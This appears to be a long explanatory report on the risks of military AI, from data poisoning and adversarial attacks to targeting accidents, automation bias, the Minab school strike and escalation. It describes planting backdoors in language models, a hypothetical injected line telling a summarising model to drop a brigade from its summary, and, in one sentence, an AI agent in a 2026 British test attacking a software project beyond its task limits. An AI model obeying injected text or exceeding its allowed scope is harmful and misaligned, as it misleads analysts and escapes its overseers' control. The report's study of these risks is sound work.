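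Maven's history shows that many people handle military training data. The project first relied on volunteers from the armed forces to label pictures. Their labelling was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they wrote swear words on the images. Commercial companies took over, and the US agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling. There is no public evidence that an enemy has poisoned this data, but such a large operation gives an enemy many people and computers to target.

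Language models learn from text gathered across the internet, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on text that included a small number of poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This suggests that a huge training set is weak protection against poisoning, although the experiment doesn't establish that a more complex fault would be as easy to plant. Armed forces that adapt commercial models inherit any faults already planted in them.

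Once a language model is in use, an enemy can feed it false instructions. The model receives its orders and the documents it analyses as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of a document for an order. Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to summarise captured messages. The enemy could add a line to one message telling the model to leave a certain brigade out of its summary. An analyst who reads only the summary would not know that anything was missing.

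Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add filters to catch them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these and similar defences. Most had originally appeared to stop nearly all attacks, but when the researchers designed attacks for each defence, they defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The tests used civilian models, but military models are adapted from similar ones. The limits on access that would contain a deceptive model would also help against these attacks.

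It may be hard to tell an enemy's interference from ordinary error. In a 2025 Air Force experiment that involved no enemy, AI produced more plans of attack than people did, and produced them faster. But some had subtle faults, such as failing to include the right sensor for the weather, and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that such faults take more expertise to correct than obvious ones. A planner who found the wrong sensor in a wartime plan would not know whether the software had made a mistake or an enemy had tampered with its weather data.

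Electronic warfare can misdirect a weapon without interfering with its AI. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, and a timing error of one millionth of a second corresponds to about 300 metres. An enemy that transmits convincing false signals can therefore lead a drone off course while its instruments appear normal. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images avoid this problem, but snow can stop them from recognising the ground.

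### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best evidence on how a very capable system performs against a determined opponent comes from the board game Go, which computer programs have played better than any human since about 2017. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. They let the attacker play against a fixed copy of KataGo and consult KataGo's network to predict its moves. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it was so weak in general that human amateurs could beat it.

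The attacker won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A competent human would have seen the danger, but KataGo had probably had little practice with such rings, which are unusual in normal play. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

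The researchers then tested three defences against this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). KataGo's developers had already trained it on examples of the ring trick, but a newly trained attacker beat this version 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The final attacker still won 81 per cent of games. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78 per cent of its games. Some defences stopped the original attack, but the new attackers usually found another version of the same trick.

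KataGo's excellent results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. An average score measures performance in common situations, but an opponent can keep creating the rare situation in which the system fails. A Go system should also be easier to defend than a military one, because the rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and the system can play millions of practice games.

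In one respect the experiments were harder on the defender than a war might be, because the attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo. An enemy without a captured drone would have far fewer chances to practise, and it might lose a tank each time it failed.

### DARPA's search for defences

In 2019, DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Existing defences mostly protected against specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance, and DARPA wanted broader ones. Its researchers developed a test bed called Armory, which lets developers try their defences against known attacks and then vary the scenario (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses a public software library that covers poisoning as well as altered images.

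By March 2024 GARD was winding down. Turek said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both altered sensor data and physical objects such as stickers, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. DefenseScoop's report gives no figures for how often the defences work. The best defence may still be weak, as it was in Go, and an enemy can also practise against the public tools. GARD produced useful ways to test defences, but there is no public evidence that it found a way to guarantee that AI systems withstand deception.

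Its successor, SABER, is meant to find out how serious the threat is in the field. Most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the system, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA's *SABER* describes the risks to AI systems on the battlefield as "largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. They may be less effective there than in a laboratory, since mud could cover the sticker, for example, or the drone might approach from the wrong side.

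SABER is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving military vehicles and then drones. The vehicles use cameras and laser sensors, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This makes the attackers' task harder, because a sticker that fools an ordinary camera won't hide a hot engine from a thermal one. DARPA also planned to give the red team different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much capturing a drone would help an enemy.

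Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, thinks earlier work focused too much on the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he points out that an enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. For example, an enemy that can blind a camera with smoke doesn't need to design a sticker that fools the model.

DARPA has publicly described its plans for SABER but not its results. In May 2026, the American software company Kitware announced a two-year contract to develop protective techniques and evaluation tools and take part in field tests, so the work will probably continue into 2028 (Kitware, 2026). The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating in October 2027, before that contract ends.

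### People are fooled too

Supporters of military AI reply that people make the same kinds of mistakes. Soldiers were bombing dummy tanks long before AI classifiers existed, and even by Bloomberg's figures they misidentified one tank in six. Some members of the Maven team believe that better software would prevent attacks on civilians and friendly troops. One of them, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", Kraus reports.

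The machine can do worse than people, as the Go games show, but it is fair to compare the two. A commander who rejects a detector because it makes mistakes still has to rely on tired soldiers looking at blurred video. The Maven team struggled to make the comparison because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that human performance is the wrong standard for AI, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Two systems with the same average loss can carry very different risks. Suppose a new decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling any one of 100 drone crews. If the crews judge independently, about 30 of them will waste a drone. If the drones all run the same detector instead, and the decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling it, the average loss is the same, but the army will probably lose either almost no drones or almost all of them.

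People and software could be more accurate together than separately, because they tend to miss different things. A person would probably recognise a tank covered in odd stickers that software might miss, but people can get bored after six hours of video and software doesn't. This depends on people checking the software's output instead of just accepting it. According to Air Force Times, every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

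Supporters also point out that engineers can update software during a war, as they did with Maven in 2022. American officers gathered satellite pictures of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv and asked the suppliers to retrain their models. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent, began to recover. Manson has said that some of the retraining happened overnight, but that the recovery took time. According to Kraus, the American unit was frequently sending Maven's findings to Ukraine by May, about three months after the invasion.

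Retraining the model may be the quickest part of an update. Before that, someone has to notice the problem and collect and label new pictures, and afterwards someone has to install the new model on every drone. The enemy may need only a few days to repaint its decoys, though it also has to find out whether they work. Fast updates are also risky, because engineers have less time to test each version or check where the pictures came from. An enemy that knows its opponent is collecting new pictures could stage misleading scenes for it to photograph.

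Ukraine has had years to adapt, but the opening days of a war over Taiwan might leave no time for several rounds of updates. Manson considers it essential that the software already suits the region and the enemy's weapons when fighting starts.

### Why peacetime tests can't settle the matter

A good test programme would catch many of these faults before a war. It could include snow, damaged vehicles, false navigation signals and every known type of decoy. DARPA's red team should make such tests more realistic, but a test can include only the tricks that the testers have thought of.

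If a detector makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. This limit applies in a war only if the situations there resemble those in the trials. An enemy that discovers a situation in which the detector always fails can recreate it as often as possible, which could push the error rate well above 0.3 per cent.

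An enemy also has good reason to save its best tricks for a war, because using them earlier would give the other side time to adapt. Spies may discover some of them, and armies can learn from other countries' wars, as the Pentagon has from Ukraine's. But methods that work against Russian jammers and camouflage may not work against China's. Manson told Hendrix that armed forces too often learn about the worst cases "in the field".

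Commanders can limit where they use a system they can't fully test. American planners told Manson they would probably accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a missed shot at sea usually hits water. They might declare an area of ocean a war zone, give civilian ships time to leave, and treat whatever remained as hostile. The detector would then only need to notice a ship, which is much easier than identifying it. But a fishing boat might not hear the warning, and the Americans would still have to keep their weapons away from their own ships.

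## What have automated weapons got wrong, and did human supervision help?

The best-documented accidents involve the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot missile system in 2003, because governments investigated them and published much of what they found. Both systems used explicit rules rather than machine learning, but their operators faced much the same problem as an officer supervising AI today, since they had a few minutes at most to decide whether what the system showed them was right.

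### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for fighters. The Vincennes had Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles so that a crew can track many objects at once.

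Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately. Its recordings showed the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members believed they were watching an F-14 fighter descending towards them and speeding up. Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the fight with the gunboats.

The confusion about the code probably began when an operator checked the plane's signal but left his equipment pointed at the airport after the plane had flown on. He then picked up a military code, most likely from an aircraft on the ground. The displays made the altitude error easier to make, because the large screens in front of Rogers showed the plane's position and course but not its height. To find out whether the plane was climbing, a sailor had to read a number on a small display, wait, and read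 it again.

The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had interpreted the information to fit the attack they expected. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had tracked the same plane and decided it was not a threat.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, looks for the causes of accidents in how the software was developed. Armed forces often leave development to contractors and give the eventual users little say in it. Ding applies this explanation to the Vincennes, to Patriot and to the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, after its crew misunderstood their touchscreen steering controls. If he is right, saying that Aegis "worked as designed" is a weak defence, because the design made a vital fact hard to see.

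On the Vincennes, Rogers decided to fire, so a rule requiring a person's approval would not have saved the airliner.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the first Patriot accident, the system itself misidentified the target. In March 2003, during the opening days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado bomber returning to base. The software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of its flight path. The plane did not answer the battery's identification signal. The crew believed a missile was about to hit them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

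A British inquiry found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they had no link to battalion headquarters. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

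A few days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot operators' screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

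The human role differed between the two shootdowns. The operators who shot down the Tornado were in the loop, meaning the system needed their approval to fire, but they had almost nothing to go on except its label for the target. In the second case, the officers thought the system would not fire until they ordered it to. They were in fact on the loop, meaning it would fire unless they stopped it, and they had only moments to realise this.

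Patriot also shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war, and its error rate was low by most standards. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions while some 60 Patriot units were deployed. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 million possible encounters, although most of the aircraft never flew near most of the units. Even a tiny chance of error in each encounter could lead to several deaths. The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

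John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied its accidents in *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017). He argued that automation does not let an army manage with less-skilled people. A highly automated system handles the easy cases and leaves the confusing ones to its supervisors, who have had little practice because the machine usually does the work. He recommended much more demanding training, which uses some of the money and staff that automation was supposed to save.

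### Boats and drones in American tests

Recent failures in tests have been less deadly. In July 2025 the Pentagon held a naval test off California to show its best autonomous boats. One, made by the American company Saronic, stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat from a rival company, BlackSea, hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported that August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat as approaching at high speed. At 30 knots, a boat covers 300 metres in about 20 seconds, so a supervisor busy with the stalled boat would have had little time to react.

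According to Reuters, a BlackSea boat had also accelerated suddenly while under tow a few weeks earlier, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Software faults and human error both contributed to the incidents.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril, another American weapons company, had stopped during a Navy exercise that May. The software had rejected its instructions and put the boats into a safe idling state. A test of Anduril's drone interceptor in August started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

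That is a reasonable defence, since tests are meant to find faults before equipment is used in war. Stopping was also a sensible way for the boats to respond to their fault on an empty stretch of sea. But a stopped boat is dangerous to any ship following it, and a missile in flight can't stop and wait for instructions.

### How much harm before someone steps in

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on both how likely it is to fail and how much harm it could do before a person corrects it. The amount of harm matters because nobody can remove every fault from a complex weapon.

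If 200 drones each make two attacks an hour and a commander halts them after 30 minutes, they will have made 200 × 2 × 0.5 = 200 attacks. With an error rate of 2 per cent, four of those attacks will have hit the wrong target, or all 200 if the drones share a fault that makes every attack go wrong.

| Way of using the drones | Attacks before the halt | Wrong attacks at a 2% error rate | Wrong attacks with a shared fault |
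|---|---|---|---|
| 200 drones, halted after 30 minutes | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| 200 drones, halted after 5 minutes | about 33 | fewer than 1 | about 33 |
| 20 drones sent first, halted after 30 minutes | 20 | fewer than 1 | 20 |

Commanders can limit the damage by halting the drones sooner or by sending a few first. Sending 20 first takes time and may warn the enemy, but it helps even if nobody can communicate with the drones during the attack.

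The half-hour also has to include the time it takes to discover the problem. Four wrong strikes among 200 may look like ordinary bad luck, so operators may not halt the drones. A shared fault should be more obvious, but only if someone can see what the drones have hit. Jamming may block both the order to stop and the video that would reveal the fault. Each Patriot accident was over in minutes, but the Army did not prevent another shootdown about ten days after the first.

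Scharre argued that a semi-autonomous weapon usually carries less of this risk, because it can't go on attacking unless a person keeps choosing targets. An operator who notices that the first strike hit a bus can refuse to authorise the second. This safeguard fails if the operator approves whatever the machine suggests.

### Who trusts the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some people make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Distrust can also be right, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a false warning of American missiles.

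Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied the difficulty of the task and how competent the analyst or system was said to be. They also measured each participant's knowledge and experience of AI, and their general trust in it.

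People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People relied more on AI if they trusted it in general. Their decisions also depended on how hard the task was and how the adviser was described.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could do harm by giving them enough knowledge to trust a system but not enough to recognise its limits. This fits Hawley's view that supervisors need more training. But the participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A trained officer might be more careful, or might be less careful after 16 hours on duty with a long list of targets. The experiment also recorded knowledge people already had, so it can't show that teaching them more would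 reduce the bias.

### Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account of weak supervision in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

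According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the system after checking several hundred names by hand and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, and one described his contribution as "a stamp of approval".

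One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but it would miss two kinds of error that the sources mentioned: policemen whose phone records resembled those of militants, and men who had the same name as a militant.

The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the system's records. The six officers agree on the main points, but they are the only source for the 90 per cent and 20-second figures.

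Even by their account, people made some of the most lethal decisions. Commanders set the minimum score and the number of civilians a strike could kill. The sources said this limit was sometimes 15 or 20 for a junior militant. Officers used another program to learn when a suspect had gone home, and chose to attack him there, where his family was likely to be with him. Better software would not have changed these policies, but the army could hardly have applied them to so many people without the software.

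### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces attacked more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 2026, about 1,000 of them on the first day. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented damage to civilian buildings, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that it also suggested which unit should strike a target, with which weapon and from which direction.

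A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which limits how much checking a given number of people could do that day. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many officers worked at once and planners had probably prepared part of the list long before the war.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, and The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175.

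A preliminary US military investigation found that American forces had carried out the strike, although President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible. The evidence also points to American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war is known to use, as the legal website Just Security notes.

The direct cause seems to have been outdated data. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

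Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the targeting system, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

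AI's role is less clear. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people. In October, a Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven took in the outdated record and recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted such recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

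These accounts are compatible. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But that person could have done so because software recommended the target. Maven's recommendation also doesn't prove that AI caused the strike. Planners working by hand from the same record could have listed the same building, and they might or might not have used the extra hours to look at a recent picture.

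The Pentagon could do most to settle this. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, but officials said they needed to look further because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had not published the findings by October 23. For now, the evidence that the record was outdated is strong, since several news organisations reported it independently. The claim that Maven recommended the school is plausible but comes from anonymous sources. Nobody has established that the strike would not have happened without AI.

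The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its investigators said US forces had "acted recklessly", according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). That judgement is about the people who planned the strike, who are legally required to check a target whatever software they use.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help, because software that compared every old record with a recent satellite picture might well have flagged the new walls at Minab. Someone would still have needed the time and authority to remove the school from the list.

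### Lethal mistakes without AI

Armed forces have often made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a hospital in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. In the other, in 2021, the attackers misidentified and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

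More time does not always prevent such errors. Before the 2021 strike, American forces had watched the driver of a white car for about eight hours, and an Air Force review blamed the mistake on confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. People also cannot always stop an attack quickly. In 2015 a gunship fired at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital for about half an hour. The charity telephoned American officers 12 minutes after the attack began, but commanders took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the attack was over. Scharre's operational risk therefore applies to weapons under human control too.

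CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reports that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. It concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot would not remove the danger to civilians. It prefers making difficult decisions earlier, when there is less pressure, as NATO forces in Afghanistan began to do in 2009. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* concludes that the risks people commonly fear from autonomous weapons are small in practice, because a weapon is only one part of a longer process with other safeguards.

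The Minab strike complicates that argument because the mistake was made at the earlier stage CNA wants to rely on, when people were compiling target records, and later safeguards did not catch it. CNA was also writing in 2018, before armed forces used software to recommend targets on this scale. Even so, the history shows that a person can't be relied on to notice a mistake.

Whether AI makes targeting safer depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. If officers without AI choose 100 targets a day and get 3 per cent wrong, they will attack three wrong targets a day. If AI lets them choose 1,000 a day and reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, they will attack ten. Using AI might still do less harm overall if the extra attacks shortened the war, but that is much harder to measure.

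An army could answer part of the question with an experiment. It would give officers old target files, some with planted faults, such as a record that still lists a clinic as a barracks. It would randomly assign the officers to work with or without the software, and give some in each group an hour per file and the others two minutes. Comparing the share of planted faults that each group caught would separate the effect of the software from the effect of haste, which nobody can do for Minab. The army would also need independent investigations of a random sample of real strikes, because it would otherwise never learn about some of its mistakes.

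## How could AI make a war escalate?

A mistaken strike does more harm if the other side retaliates. Strategists use "escalation" to mean any rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when leaders intend it, inadvertent when they intend an act but don't foresee that it will escalate the conflict, and accidental when the act itself was a mistake. Wars escalated in all three ways long before AI, but AI could make each more likely.

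### Accidents that look deliberate

Rival navies often operate close together in peacetime. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat mistakes a searchlight for gunfire and sinks a rival's boat. The rival's government has lost a crew and can't tell that the attack was a mistake, so it assumes someone ordered it and sinks a boat in return. The first government, which ordered no attack, sees this as unprovoked and retaliates. Its engineers may need days to find out what went wrong, and by then an apology may not help.

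Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people might not know whether a machine's surprising act was intentional, and that public anger over dead service members could stop leaders from backing down. He mentioned "Remember the Maine", an American slogan from 1898, when the explosion of a battleship in Havana helped cause a war with Spain. But he also said that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, only of miscalculation.

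On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The missile was unarmed and hit neither civilians nor a military target, and Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball, 2022). India first blamed a technical malfunction. Its inquiry later found that three officers had not followed procedure, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). The air force told a court that the missile's "combat connectors" had stayed attached, according to Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. His title suggests that some Pakistanis still doubt the official explanation.

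India handled its accidental missile launch badly. Pakistani officials complained that India had said nothing for more than 24 hours, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement*. Media reports cited in South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia* said India never used the hotline between the two armed forces. Pakistan's military spokesman nevertheless called the missile "certainly unarmed" and did not accuse India of firing it on purpose.

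An Indian government lawyer told a court that the accidental launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022 "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The lawyer was defending a dismissal over the accident and had reason to stress the danger. But the United States Institute of Peace also warns that such accidents can easily escalate during a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan in 2019. The 2022 accident involved one missile and happened in a calmer period, and Pakistani officers had time to think. If a software fault made many weapons fire at once, it would look much more like an attack.

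### Orders that rely on judgement

In a crisis, commanders may give deliberately vague orders. Scharre's example is telling troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. A lieutenant who sees a boat approaching fast can hold fire because peace talks began yesterday, or because the boat's guns are covered. Conventional software needs a more definite rule. If engineers program a patrol boat to fire on anything that comes within 500 metres after a warning, it will fire on a boat whose steering has jammed. A rival that learns the rule could also provoke a shot to have an excuse for a larger attack.

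Scharre thinks that autonomous weapons would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis more likely to escalate. Language models handle vague instructions better than older software, and he accepts that AI may eventually understand the consequences of using force. But he doubts that it would do so reliably in a situation unlike its training data. Researchers have begun to examine this in wargames. Human judgement isn't always reliable either, as when the captain of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

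### When no crew is at risk

A leader who would not risk pilots over a rival's territory may be willing to send drones. The rival may also be more willing to shoot at them, since nobody is on board. Both sides may take more small hostile steps, any of which could kill someone on the ground. Scharre believes Russia has flown drones into NATO airspace to gradually weaken the alliance's deterrence.

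The lack of a crew can also make restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found that argument harder to make if an American crew had died.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay suggests that fighting with robots could lead an enemy to escalate. War is partly a contest over how much each side will suffer for its aims, and a state that fights with robots doesn't show that it would accept any deaths. To find out whether it would, its enemy may attack civilians, extend the war to places without robots, or prolong it. Lindsay sees some evidence of this in American drone campaigns, but he presents the wider argument as speculation.

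### Software that spreads beyond its target

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. The plant's computers had no internet connection, so the attackers could not direct the worm once it was inside. They had to program it in advance to copy itself between machines, recognise the right equipment and sabotage it. Stuxnet also infected tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, but did them little harm because its sabotage code ran only on equipment set up like Iran's.

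In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread automatically through company networks and made computers unusable. It hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug company Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

A cyberattack that spreads beyond its target can harm countries outside the original conflict, which may then retaliate. But Stuxnet did not start a war, and Western governments responded to NotPetya with public blame and sanctions. They might have been less restrained if NotPetya had cut off heating in winter and killed people.

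Neither program used machine learning. An AI agent could search for new ways into a network instead of relying on those its makers had programmed, so they would find it harder to predict where it would go. In the British test in July 2026, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 attacked a public software project that was outside the limits of its task.

### Competition in speed

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that people and machines together currently make the best decisions, but machines alone can make the fastest. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to decide faster, even if their decisions are bad.

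Whether an officer working with software does better than software alone depends on the task. For example, the officer and software together might make the right choice 90 per cent of the time but need two minutes, while software alone might be right 60 per cent of the time and need one second. The officer would be too slow to respond to a missile arriving in 90 seconds, but the two minutes would hardly matter when deciding on a plan that will take a week to carry out.

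States are under the most pressure to automate decisions that must be made quickly, such as when to fire the guns that defend ships against missiles. But when one side's attacks get faster, the other has less time for the decisions its people still make, so it may automate some of those too. Each step can make sense for the state that takes it, yet both may end up with forces that act faster than their leaders can follow.

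Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human decisions a battlefield "singularity". Scharre cites an article on this by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, among others. The American writers John Allen and Amir Husain call something similar "hyperwar". Scharre worries that leaders would struggle to limit or end such a war. A "flash war", named after a stock-market crash, is a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene.

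### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

That afternoon, when investors were already nervous about European debt, an American fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of American shares. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official investigation.

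High-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them. This raised trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. At the worst point, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly passing them back and forth, and added only about 200 to their holdings.

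Schapiro (2010) said in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that the main American share indexes fell more than 5 per cent in five minutes and recovered almost completely a few minutes later. She was then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets.

The fund's algorithm was crude, but it ran as programmed. The crash came from how it interacted with other firms' programs, which the fund could not have discovered by testing its own algorithm alone. Armed forces have the same problem, because even if two states each test their weapons thoroughly, neither can test them against the other's real software before a crisis.

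The futures exchange's software stopped the fall by automatically pausing trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that the share market had no such pause and kept falling. CME had an interest in saying so, but the official investigators also concluded that pausing a market can work.

### Why war has no circuit breaker

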